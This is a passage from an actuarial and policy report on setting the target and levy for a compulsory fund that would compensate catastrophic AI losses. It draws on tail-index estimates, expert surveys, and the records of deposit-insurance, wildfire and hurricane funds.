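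The method works best when everyone agrees on the maximum, H. For pandemics H is the population, but for AI losses in dollars H is disputed. The mean grows roughly as H^(1−α), so at α = 0.62, raising H from the lowest candidate ($120 trillion) to the highest ($80,000 trillion) multiplies the mean by about 12.

| Losses | Sample | Tail index α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber events with several victims | More than 150 events, measured by victims | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
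| Cyber losses in money | Earlier published studies | 0.6–0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses | Eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Marine liability | Large insurance claims | 0.9–1.25 | Albrecher and Beirlant |
| Epidemic deaths | 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 0.62 (interval 0.4–1.7) | Cirillo and Taleb |

Most of these estimates are near or below 1, and few exclude 1 with confidence.

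### Records of AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents have grown quickly, but they were not designed to measure financial losses. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so nobody can calculate a tail index for losses from them.

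*RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. This exponent describes how news coverage concentrates on a few incidents. Coverage doesn't reliably track losses, because a chatbot scandal can be widely reported and cost little, and newspapers may never learn of an expensive failure inside a company.

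Other records contain few severe events. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents are rated negligible or minor in severity. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, looked for insurance data on AI agents and concluded that no histories of closed claims exist yet, so they simulated a portfolio and based the size of its losses on 31 public cases. Those cases may be enough to compare ways of pricing ordinary policies, as they intended, but they provide almost no information about a loss of $100 billion.

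### Asking insurers about events that have not happened

The US government faced a similar lack of data on terrorism. Its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the Treasury shares very large terrorism losses with insurers, has run an annual "data call" since 2016. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the process in an essay for AI Frontiers:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed scenario of an attack, usually unlike any that has occurred.
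2. It publishes the scenario and sends insurers reporting forms. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums.
3. Each insurer works out what the attack would cost under the policies it has actually sold, including property damage and disability claims.
4. The insurer divides that total into what it would pay itself and what the government would pay.
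5. An outside statistical firm collects the answers and passes anonymous totals to the Treasury.

At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The scenarios are specific enough for an underwriter to look up the affected buildings. An earlier scenario placed a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta and gave the wind speed. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time they attack a large cloud provider with malware. The instructions give the coordinates of the crash and assume that the cloud service returns within a week.

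One modelled attack on nuclear power plants, which released a large amount of radioactive material, caused total losses of more than $240 billion. The modelled scenarios have also moved closer to AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes models of ransomware attacks and of the sudden failure of a leading certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites.

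Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and insurers already have the staff and models to estimate losses. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off further catastrophes, so a scenario confined to a few data centres may be a poor template.

A more basic limitation is that the data call collects estimates of what an event would cost, but not how likely it is. It also relies on existing policies, so it misses uninsured harm. The answers can help set a fund's limit, but calculating a levy requires a separate estimate of frequency.

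*Dark Speculation*, a theoretical paper on war-gaming and underwriting that Carpenter wrote with other colleagues, proposes a way to estimate both the annual probability and the cost of an AI catastrophe. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride in before the system closes. A separate group of underwriters then estimates the two numbers. An agency combines the story and the estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions the next story, so each round covers one event that had not been imagined before.

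The paper also calculates what an analyst loses by relying on past events and casual guesswork. If such an analyst notices a share π of the imagined risks, the expected loss they miss is

(1 − π) × event frequency × mean severity.

If the imagined events would cost $2 billion a year on average and π is a quarter, the analyst misses $1.5 billion a year. This assumes the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume these errors cancel out. Errors in estimates of unprecedented events are more likely to be multiplicative. An underwriter who is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low produces estimates that average about five times the true loss.

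Scenarios can also produce an estimate of α, but the estimate is unstable. Suppose underwriters think that an AI event costs more than $10 billion once in 30 years and more than $240 billion once in 300 years. On a Pareto tail, α is then ln 10/ln 24 = 0.72. If they put the larger event at once in 3,000 years instead, α is 1.45. The mean loss is infinite in the first case and finite in the second, though hardly anyone can tell the two frequencies apart by judgement.

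### What surveys of experts add

Surveys on AI catastrophe mostly cover extinction and similar outcomes, so they can inform the separate probability of extinction but not α. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%, and the mean was 16%. Other respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. That median should have been lower than the first, because the second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen.

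*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 tournament between subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over the period, the two extinction figures correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500 per year.

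Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and AI risk specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Neither group has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so a fund designer has little reason to discard either group's estimate.

### What averaging does to the tail

Averaging experts is harmless for a single probability, such as that of extinction, but not for a whole loss distribution. If expert i has a weight of wᵢ, the combined tail is

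P(X > x) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(X > x),

and far out almost all of it comes from whoever expects the largest losses.

Suppose three equally weighted experts accept the running example, with one event every ten years, but choose different values of α (1.5, 1 and 0.5). Averaging their tail probabilities gives a trillion-dollar event about once every 920 years, and 97% of that frequency comes from the expert who chose 0.5. Averaging their values of α instead would give α = 1 and one such event every 10,000 years. Even a 1% weight on α = 0.5, with the other 99% on α = 1.5, makes trillion-dollar events eleven times as frequent as under α = 1.5 alone and makes the mean infinite.

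The combined tail can be fat even if no individual expert believes in fat tails. Let each expert use an exponential distribution, the simplest severity model in *Dark Speculation*, and let them disagree only about the mean loss m. Write r for 1/m, and suppose that r varies across experts according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Averaging their tails gives

∫ exp(−rx) g(r) dr = (1 + x/b)^(−a),

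where g is the gamma density. This is a generalised Pareto tail with α = a, so the extent of the disagreement sets the tail index. The table compares the mean losses expected by experts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of the panel.

| Ratio of the high expert's mean loss to the low expert's | Combined α |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2 |
| 22 | 1 |
| 171 | 0.5 |

A 22-fold disagreement would be unsurprising for AI catastrophes, since the medians of two groups of forecasters already differ eightfold on extinction. Disagreement between experts fattens the tail as scarce observations do in Weitzman's argument, by leaving the scale unknown. A real panel is finite, so its combined tail eventually falls as fast as that of its most pessimistic member, though adding a more pessimistic expert moves that point further out.

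Another common rule averages the logarithms of the experts' densities. Applied to the same panel, it gives an exponential distribution with a finite mean, so the choice of rule can determine whether the expected loss is finite. For a levy, the plain average is the correct rule if each weight is the probability that the expert is right. But those weights are guesses, so a designer should keep the individual curves to show how much the result depends on any one expert.

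### What a fund designer should write down

The next large loss would change any single estimate of α, so the designer should record a range. On present evidence, 0.6 to 1.5 is defensible. The lower end comes from cyber losses and epidemics, and the upper end allows for the possibility that policy limits, finite networks and emergency responses thin the tail. Because the range is based on other hazards, the designer should also name those hazards and give the number of events behind each estimate and the unit of loss.

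The frequency of large losses needs its own range, separate from the range for their size. If three events above $1 billion occur in thirty years, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from one in 48 years to one in 3.4 years. If no such event occurs in three years, a true rate of one a year would still produce that record 5% of the time. Because AI use is growing rapidly, any estimated rate will soon be out of date, so the fund's designer should also state the level of use to which it applies.

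Whether uncertainty in α or in the event rate matters more depends on the size of the fund. Moving α from 1.5 to 0.6 makes losses above $10 billion eight times as frequent, while the interval for the event rate, estimated from three events, spans a factor of 14. Counting events properly therefore matters more than refining α for a fund that pays up to about $10 billion. α matters more for a fund that covers losses above $1 trillion, because the same change makes those losses 500 times as frequent.

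The last item is a short list of named scenarios that do not overlap. Each should have a description detailed enough for an underwriter to estimate its cost, ranges for the total and insured losses, and a range for the annual probability, with the names of those who supplied it. Extinction should be listed separately, with a probability but no insurance claim.

The designer can then check the scenarios against the curve. With one event above $1 billion every ten years, a loss above $240 billion occurs once in about 270 years if α is 0.6 and once in about 37,000 years if α is 1.5. If underwriters give a single scenario of that size an annual probability of one in 1,000, α cannot be higher than 0.84 at that event rate. The designer has to lower the top of the range, raise the event rate or challenge the underwriters' estimate, and should record which and why.

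## Setting the fund's target

A designer with a range for α, an event rate and a list of scenarios still needs a rule for turning them into a sum of money. Some of the usual rules don't produce a figure when the mean loss is infinite.

### Rules for a target

A fund can aim to hold a multiple of its expected annual loss, such as ten years' worth. In the running example, an event above $1 billion occurs once in ten years, so ten years of expected losses equal the mean cost of one such event. That mean is infinite when α is 1 or less.

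A quantile rule sets the target at the loss that events exceed once in N years on average. The EU's Solvency II rules for insurers are of this kind and require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If r events occur each year, losses above x occur r(x/L)^(−α) times a year. Setting that rate equal to 1/N gives

x = L(rN)^(1/α),

which is finite for every α.

Swiss insurers must hold enough to cover the average of the worst 1% of years. For a Pareto tail, the average loss beyond a quantile q is αq/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. This average is three times q at α = 1.5 and eleven times q at α = 1.1. The table shows the results of all three rules for the running example, with a ceiling where a rule needs one.

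| Rule | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years' expected loss, no ceiling | $3.0 billion | infinite | infinite |
| The same, ceiling of $1 trillion | $2.9 billion | $7.9 billion | $62 billion |
| The same, ceiling of $100 trillion | $3.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $631 billion |
| Loss exceeded once in 100 years | $4.6 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years | $22 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
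| Average loss beyond the once-in-100-years loss, no ceiling | $13.9 billion | infinite | infinite |
| The same, ceiling of $1 trillion | $13.3 billion | $56 billion | $532 billion |
| The same, ceiling of $100 trillion | $13.9 billion | $102 billion | $6.2 trillion |

A quantile needs no ceiling because it depends only on how often losses exceed a given amount, not on how far they exceed it. This is a weakness when hazards differ in their most extreme losses. If two hazards each exceed $10 billion once in 100 years, but have tail indices of 1 and 2 beyond that point, the first causes a trillion-dollar loss once in 10,000 years and the second once in a million years. A fund sized to the 1-in-100-year loss would have the same target for both.

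Using the median loss beyond the quantile instead of the average avoids an infinite result but adds no information. Half of the events that exceed the once-in-100-years loss also exceed the once-in-200-years loss, so the median is the quantile for a period twice as long.

A fund can also aim to cover a specific scenario. The target is then finite however fat the tail is, but estimating how often the fund will fall short requires a frequency for the scenario. For the $240 billion scenario discussed earlier, plausible values of α gave frequencies that differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

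Designers often choose the worst event on record as their scenario. If events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the next event after n of them has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the worst so far, whether the tail is thin or fat. The tail index α determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. For a Pareto tail, a new record is more than double the old one with probability 2^(−α), which is 35% at α = 1.5 and 71% at α = 0.5.

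Bank funds usually set their targets as a share of the deposits they protect, so the target is finite and grows with the industry. AI has no obvious equivalent, because many of the losses would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. A fund could use revenue, computing power or usage as the base, but none of these limits how much harm a developer can do.

A target set as a fixed share of exposure can also grow too slowly. Suppose AI use doubles and events become twice as frequent. The target doubles, while the once-in-100-years loss rises by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 1.6 at α = 1.5, 2 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 0.5. Below α = 1, the fund would have to hold a rising share of exposure to keep the same chance of running out.

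### Filling the fund before the event

Quantiles are finite at every α, but a levy may take too long to reach them. Suppose the levy raises $1 billion a year, the fund earns no interest, and it needs T years to reach a once-in-N-years target. The chance that an event larger than the target comes first is

1 − exp(−T/N).

A smaller event can also exhaust the fund before it is full. During the first year the balance is below $1 billion, so any event in the example would exceed it. After t years the balance is t billion dollars, and events larger than that occur at a rate of 0.1 × t^(−α) a year. The last column of the table sums these rates over the filling period. This slightly understates the risk because it ignores money already spent on smaller events.

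| Target | α | Years to fill | Chance that an event above the target comes first | Chance that some event exceeds the balance at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once-in-100-years loss | 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.5% | 19% |
| Once-in-100-years loss | 1 | 10 | 9.5% | 28% |
| Once-in-100-years loss | 0.5 | 100 | 63% | 85% |
| Once-in-1,000-years loss | 1.5 | 22 | 2.1% | 23% |
| Once-in-1,000-years loss | 1 | 100 | 9.5% | 43% |
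| Once-in-1,000-years loss | 0.5 | 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Choosing a longer return period N has opposite effects above and below α = 1, because the ratio of the target to the return period, T/N, is proportional to N^(1/α − 1). Above α = 1, the ratio falls as N rises, so a fund with a more cautious target is more likely to fill before an event that exceeds the target. At α = 1, the chance is the same for every N. Below α = 1, the target grows faster than the time between the events it is meant to cover, so a fund with a more cautious target will almost certainly not fill in time.

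These figures assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely for AI. At α = 1, the once-in-100-years loss is proportional to the event rate. If that rate grows continuously at g a year, the target after t years is 10 × exp(gt) billion dollars, while the balance is only t billion. The balance never reaches the target if g is above about 3.7%. If the levy rises in step with the event rate, the target is always ten times the current year's levy. The balance is always less than 1/g times that levy, because most of the money came in when the levy was lower, so the fund still never fills if g is 10% or more. AI use is growing much faster than that, and if large events became more frequent at a similar pace, the fund would need a large opening contribution or borrowed money.

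### When pooling makes large losses more likely

A fund pools the risks of many developers. Pooling independent risks usually makes each member's share of the losses more predictable if the losses have a finite mean, but it can make that share less predictable if the mean is infinite.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent Pareto losses with the same tail index α of 1 or less, and let θ₁, …, θₙ be shares that add up to 1. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that

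P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X₁ > x) for every x.

Someone who takes a share of several losses is therefore at least as likely to pay more than any given amount as someone who takes one whole loss. Chen and Wang call this a diversification penalty. The penalty also applies to some losses that tend to offset one another, where pooling ordinarily works best.

The result does not depend on risk aversion, as *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) emphasises. Anyone who would rather lose less should prefer the single loss. The preference reverses if the X's are profits, because spreading then makes a large profit more likely.

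The penalty arises because the largest loss dominates the total. When the average of n pooled losses exceeds some very large x, it is usually because one of them exceeds nx. Each loss does so with probability proportional to (nx)^(−α), and the chance that any of the n does is about n times as large. The average is therefore about n^(1−α) times as likely to exceed x as a single loss is. With ten losses, that factor is 0.32 at α = 1.5, 1 at α = 1 and 3.2 at α = 0.5.

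For two Pareto losses with α = 1/2, there is an exact formula for the chance that their average exceeds a given level, which Chen, Embrechts and Wang credit to a 2002 paper by Embrechts and colleagues. With losses measured in units of L, the chance that one loss exceeds y is 1/√y, and the chance that the average of two exceeds y is √(2y − 1)/y. In the running example, a single event has a 10% chance of costing more than $100 billion, while the average cost of two events has a 14.1% chance of exceeding that amount.

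Ibragimov proved the same inequality in 2005 for positive stable losses with an infinite mean. A distribution is stable here if the sum of n independent losses has the same distribution as one loss multiplied by n^(1/α). At α = 1/2, the sum is distributed as n² times one loss, so the average is distributed as n times one loss. If ten developers split such losses equally, each one's share would be distributed as ten times the loss it would have faced alone.

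Victims as a group are no worse off with a common fund. Suppose each of n developers sets aside R, and developer i causes losses of Xᵢ. If they keep their reserves separate, the unpaid losses are the sum of max(Xᵢ − R, 0). If they combine their reserves, the unpaid losses are max(ΣXᵢ − nR, 0), which is never larger, because money that one developer doesn't need can pay another's victims. The drawback for developers is that an event at any one of them can use up everyone's reserves.

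However, economies of scale disappear. The table compares the reserves needed for ten independent risks and for one, given the same small chance of running out. The figures are exact in the row for stable losses with α = 0.5 and approximate in the other two.

| α | Total reserve for ten risks | Reserve per risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 times the reserve for one | 0.46 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 time |
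| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |

At α = 0.5, an insurer would need ten times as much capital per developer to cover ten developers as to cover one, so protection would not get cheaper for each developer as more of them joined.

Limited liability caps a company's loss at its capital, and somebody else bears the rest. Because of this cap, pooling can help the company's shareholders if the pool is large enough. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, model insurers with limited liability and heavy-tailed risks. They find that insurers may refuse to offer catastrophe cover or join a reinsurance market even when the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. Sharing a few such risks can be worse than holding one, so no insurer wants to begin unless many others do. Ibragimov and his coauthors suggest that a central agency might be able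 to coordinate the insurers, and a compulsory fund could play that role.

If society's loss has a ceiling, pooling makes average losses near the ceiling less likely but large ones well below it more likely. For two events with α = 0.5 and losses capped at $1 trillion each, the chance that the average loss exceeds $100 billion is still 14.1%, compared with 10% for one event. The chance that it exceeds $600 billion is about 0.4%, compared with 4.1% for one event, because both losses would have to exceed $200 billion.

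With a ceiling on losses, the law of large numbers eventually applies, but slowly. The pool needs about 40 independent events to bring the standard deviation of the average loss down to half the mean if the ceiling is $1 trillion, and about 420 if it is $100 trillion. At one event every ten years, that would take about 400 and 4,200 years. Adding developers helps only if their losses are independent, and a few providers supply most of the AI market.

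### How four real funds chose their targets

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, aims for a fund worth 2% of insured deposits. The legal minimum is 1.35%. Felton (2025) explains in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* that FDIC staff used records of the fund's losses and income from 1950 to 2010 to calculate how large it would have needed to be to stay above zero without raising levies in a crisis. It would have needed more than 2.25% before the crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and about 2% before the one that began in 2008. Felton also calls 2% the lowest level that would have kept the balance positive since 1950 without higher levies, which is inconsistent with the 2.25% figure.

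The 2% target is therefore a share of exposure based on two historical scenarios. If crises were independent draws from one distribution, the next would have a one-in-three chance of being worse than both. Felton accepts that a ratio above 2% would improve the fund's chances and recommends treating the target as a minimum.

The FDIC's deposit insurance fund has never reached its target of 2% of insured deposits. From 2016 to 2022, bank failures cost it an average of about $172 million a year. In 2023, five failures cost it an estimated $18.8 billion, more than a hundred times that average, and the ratio fell to 1.11% (Mitchell and Kleinpaste 2026, *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?*). The $18.8 billion excludes losses from the government's decision during the crisis to protect uninsured depositors as well, which the FDIC is recovering through a special levy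 on banks. A target based on insured deposits could not have allowed for that decision. An AI fund could face the same pressure to pay for harms outside its original terms.

The fund kept a positive balance and has been recovering since. The FDIC already had a restoration plan from 2020, when a surge in deposits pushed the ratio below the legal minimum of 1.35% even though no large bank had failed. The plan's deadline for returning to that minimum was 30 September 2028, according to Reg Report's *FDIC continues 2% target ratio for deposit insurance fund* (2024). The ratio reached 1.36% in June 2025, and the FDIC (2026) put it at 1.48% for the second quarter of 2026.

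The fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC, equal to 1.42% of insured deposits. Reaching 2% would have taken about $63 billion more. Even so, the agency proposed lowering its levy rates in June 2026. The Kansas City Fed reports that the proposal would cut the initial rates by 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for small banks. For large banks, it would cut them by 1 basis point while the ratio is below 2%, according to ICBA's *FDIC proposes reducing DIF assessments for community banks*.

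Mitchell and Kleinpaste, writing for the American Bankers Association, argue that the 2% target needs recalculating. The original study counted losses when the fund set money aside for them, and much of that money later proved unnecessary. The fund set aside $102.6 billion from early 2008 to early 2010, but failures between 2008 and 2013 eventually cost about $69 billion. Using the final costs could give a lower target. They concede that this might understate the tail risk as people saw it during the crisis. That perceived risk matters because a fund has to pay and keep depositors' confidence before anyone knows the final cost.

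The target for the EU's Single Resolution Fund is also a share of exposure, at least 1% of covered deposits. The fund reached the planned €78 billion after eight years of bank contributions, as Davi reports in *Banks, stop the 'levies' for the Single Resolution Fund*. The Single Resolution Board checks the target each year and will do so again at the beginning of 2027. No bank failure has yet tested the fund. When Spain's Banco Popular failed in 2017, its investors absorbed the losses and another bank bought it for one euro.

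Regulators filled the fund on schedule, but it has faced no large claims so far, so its record doesn't show that 1% is enough. EU law normally requires a failing bank's shareholders and creditors to absorb losses of at least 8% of its liabilities before the fund contributes, and it limits the fund's contribution to 5% of those liabilities. Even with these rules, one bank with €1.6 trillion in liabilities could use up the €81 billion the fund held at the end of 2025.

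California set its Wildfire Fund at a fixed $21 billion. Lawmakers created it in 2019, after equipment owned by the utility PG&E started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The fund reimburses utilities for wildfire claims that exceed their insurance. Half the money comes from utility shareholders and half from customers, who pay a charge on their bills for about 15 years (Halvorsen 2026, *California's Wildfire Fund Faces Depletion*). The law also presumes that a utility with a valid safety certificate acted prudently, so regulators can deny reimbursement only if they have serious doubt about its conduct.

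The Eaton fire tested the fund in January 2025. Equipment belonging to Southern California Edison started the fire, which killed 19 people in Altadena. Halvorsen reports that it is likely to drain the fund faster than planners had projected. By July 2026 the utility had offered victims more than $750 million through its compensation programme, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). Many claims take years to settle, so that amount is a poor guide to the final cost.

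Lawmakers first responded with Senate Bill 254, passed in September 2025, which provided for up to $18 billion in further contributions from utilities and their customers. In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom tried to reduce what utilities owe after fires because he was concerned that rising costs were driving investors away. Kuang and Sumagaysay (2026) report in *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan* that he gave up the plan after insurers, consumer advocates and fire survivors objected that it would shift those costs onto others. The narrower agreement that replaced it sets up a faster way to pay survivors, bars private equity groups from investing in wildfire claims, and denies chief executives their bonuses in years when their companies cause fatal fires. After a single fire, the state had to decide again who should pay while victims were still waiting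 for compensation.

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund comes closest to a quantile rule, although state law sets its $17 billion limit for a season. The fund estimates that a season would exhaust that limit about once in 26 years. If its balance keeps growing by about $2.4 billion a year, as projected for 2026, it will reach $17 billion about three years after the end of 2025. There is about a one in nine chance that a season will exhaust the limit before then.

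The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 used up the cash in Florida's catastrophe fund, so the fund issued bonds and repaid them through a surcharge on most property and casualty insurance policies in the state. The fund could set a modest target because the law let it collect from a much larger group of people after a disaster. AI developers have no comparable group of policyholders, and the largest developers might be insolvent after a catastrophe that one of them caused.

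### Starting from a target the levy can reach

Data from other hazards support values of α between 0.6 and 1.5. Across that range, the once-in-100-years loss in the running example varies from $4.6 billion to $46 billion, and the once-in-1,000-years loss from $22 billion to $2.2 trillion. A designer who picks a return period first still has to choose an α from that range, and at long return periods that choice almost entirely determines the fund's target.

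It is safer for the designer to pick balances that the levy could reach within a few decades and then calculate how often the damage from an event would exceed each one.

| Balance | Exceeded at α = 0.6 | Exceeded at α = 1 | Exceeded at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | once in 40 years | once in 100 years | once in 316 years |
| $20 billion | once in 60 years | once in 200 years | once in about 890 years |
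| $50 billion | once in 105 years | once in 500 years | once in about 3,500 years |

At $1 billion a year, a $20 billion fund takes 20 years to fill. The chance that an event above $20 billion comes first is 28% at α = 0.6 and 2% at α = 1.5. With a $50 billion target, the fund could cover larger events once full, but at α = 0.6 the chance that an event above $50 billion comes before the fund is full rises to 38%. If the designer believes α is probably below 1, collecting the levy faster or starting with a larger contribution does more good than raising the target.

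The rule should also cover what happens after a payout. The FDIC's restoration plan set a ratio to regain and a deadline for doing so, whereas California had to negotiate new contributions after the Eaton fire. For an AI fund, the law could set a deadline for rebuilding the balance and require a new estimate of the event rate before rebuilding starts, since the event that emptied the fund would be evidence that the old estimate was too low.

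## Setting the levy rate

The right rate for a levy depends on whether it is meant to finance a fund or to change how developers behave. A financing levy has to cover what the fund expects to pay, which is finite because the fund's payouts are limited. A corrective levy, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, charges developers for the harm they can expect to cause other people, so that they take as much care as they would if they bore that harm themselves. A carbon tax is the usual example. Because a corrective levy covers harm beyond the fund's limit, its rate depends on how fat the tail of the damage distribution is and on the ceiling on possible damage.

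### What the fund expects to pay

A fund with a limit of H pays an event's full cost X up to H, so its payout is the smaller of the two amounts, min(X, H). The mean of a loss equals the area under its exceedance curve. Every event in the running example costs at least L, so the exceedance probability is 1 up to L and (x/L)^(−α) from there to H. Adding the two areas gives

E[min(X, H)] = L + L[(H/L)^(1−α) − 1]/(1 − α),

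or L[1 + ln(H/L)] when α = 1.

If L is $1 billion, H is $20 billion and α is 0.5, the expected payout per event is 1 + (√20 − 1)/0.5 = $7.9 billion. At one event every ten years, the expected payout is $0.79 billion a year. The table gives the results for other values.

| Limit or ceiling (H) | Yearly average at α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.40 billion | $0.79 billion |
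| $100 billion | $0.28 billion | $0.56 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.29 billion | $0.79 billion | $6.2 billion |
| $100 trillion | $0.30 billion | $1.25 billion | $63 billion |

For a fund that pays at most $20 billion per event, moving α from 1.5 to 0.5 triples the expected payout. The expected payout cannot exceed $2 billion a year, which is the event rate multiplied by the limit. Uncertainty about the event rate has a larger effect. With α = 1, the expected payout ranges from $0.08 billion to $1.2 billion a year across the earlier interval of one event in 48 years to one in 3.4 years.

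This robustness weakens if the fund pays only the upper part of a loss. If private insurers cover the first $10 billion and the fund covers the next $10 billion, the fund's expected payout is about $0.02 billion a year at α = 1.5 and $0.26 billion at α = 0.5, a fourteenfold difference.

A levy equal to the expected payout only keeps the fund at its current level on average, so filling an empty $20 billion fund in 20 years takes another $1 billion a year. The designer should state the two amounts separately, because the filling charge can stop once the fund reaches its target, while the charge for expected payouts has to continue.

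### What the harm costs everyone else

The last row of the table also gives the corrective levy if society's losses have a ceiling of $100 trillion. It ranges from $0.30 billion to $63 billion a year, a factor of about 200. With the highest candidate ceiling, $80,000 trillion for all human lives, the levy at α = 0.5 rises to $1.8 trillion a year. Without a ceiling, the levy is infinite at α = 1 and α = 0.5.

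Even if the tail is thin, the corrective levy also has to include the expected harm from extinction. If one event in a million ends humanity, extinction adds $12 billion to $80 billion to the expected harm per event, depending on the value placed on lives. This adds $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year, at least four times the total graded loss at α = 1.5.

A designer therefore has to resolve the argument about the tail to defend a corrective levy, but not to defend a financing levy. If the designer presents one rate as serving both purposes, objections to the corrective part could defeat the financing part too. At α = 0.5 and a $100 trillion ceiling, the corrective levy would also raise about 80 times the expected payouts of a $20 billion fund, so the law would have to provide another use for the surplus.

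### Why loadings grow with uncertainty about the tail

Uncertainty about α raises the loading partly because the expected loss rises more when α falls by 0.5 than it drops when α rises by 0.5. If the designer gives equal credence to α values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the fund's average payout is $0.48 billion a year, 21% more than at α = 1. For the corrective levy with a $100 trillion ceiling, the same weights give an average of $22 billion a year, 17 times the α = 1 figure.

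Capital has a larger effect on what private insurers charge. An insurer has to hold enough money to pay a very bad year's claims, and its investors want a return on that money. The premium is then roughly

expected payout + required return × capital held.

Suppose the insurer covers only this risk, without a limit, and wants enough capital to survive the once-in-200-years loss. If it knows that α is 1, it needs $20 billion. If it considers the three values equally likely, it needs about $59 billion, because most of the very large losses come from the α = 0.5 case. At a required return of 10%, uncertainty about α raises the yearly capital charge from $2 billion to about $5.9 billion.

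A $20 billion limit brings the charge back to $2 billion, since the insurer can never owe more than the limit for an event. At α = 1, the premium would still be $2.4 billion, which is six times the expected payout and 12% of the limit. An insurer with many unrelated risks could charge less because the same capital would support all of them.

Insurers have indicated rates of a similar size for AI. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He doesn't expect insurers to offer cover much beyond $500 million. Cyber insurance, by comparison, typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

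High loadings can turn out to be justified. Trout cites a 1981 study of the premiums for US nuclear plants, which implied that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, when the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers were closer. But insurers can load only for risks they have thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost.

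Standard pricing methods may leave the charge for uncertainty out of the loading. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, points out that these methods don't account for the ambiguity in model projections caused by scarce data on extreme events. A designer who takes an expected loss from a single model should therefore add the charge explicitly.

A compulsory fund doesn't have to pay investors for capital it builds up itself. But it still faces the risk that investors would be paid to bear, because a large event can happen before the fund has enough to cover it. A low loading reduces what developers pay but leaves more of that risk with victims or taxpayers.

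### Fees set by a survey of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a corrective charge for risks that no insurer will cover. The government would take over AI developers' liability for disasters in return for a fee on each training run. Participation would be compulsory for any developer training a model above a threshold of effective compute, the number of computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

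The US government indemnified nuclear operators in a similar way, but it calculated their fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed factor, so running the plant more carefully didn't lower the fee. Trout wants to base the fee on risk instead. A government agency would estimate how bad each of several disasters would be, and a yearly survey would supply the probabilities. Respondents would include independent experts and AI developers.

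Nobody can check an answer about a disaster that has not happened, so Trout proposes to reward respondents with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised by Drazen Prelec. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In Prelec's method the score is

ln(actual share / predicted share),

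where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A further payment rewards accurate predictions.

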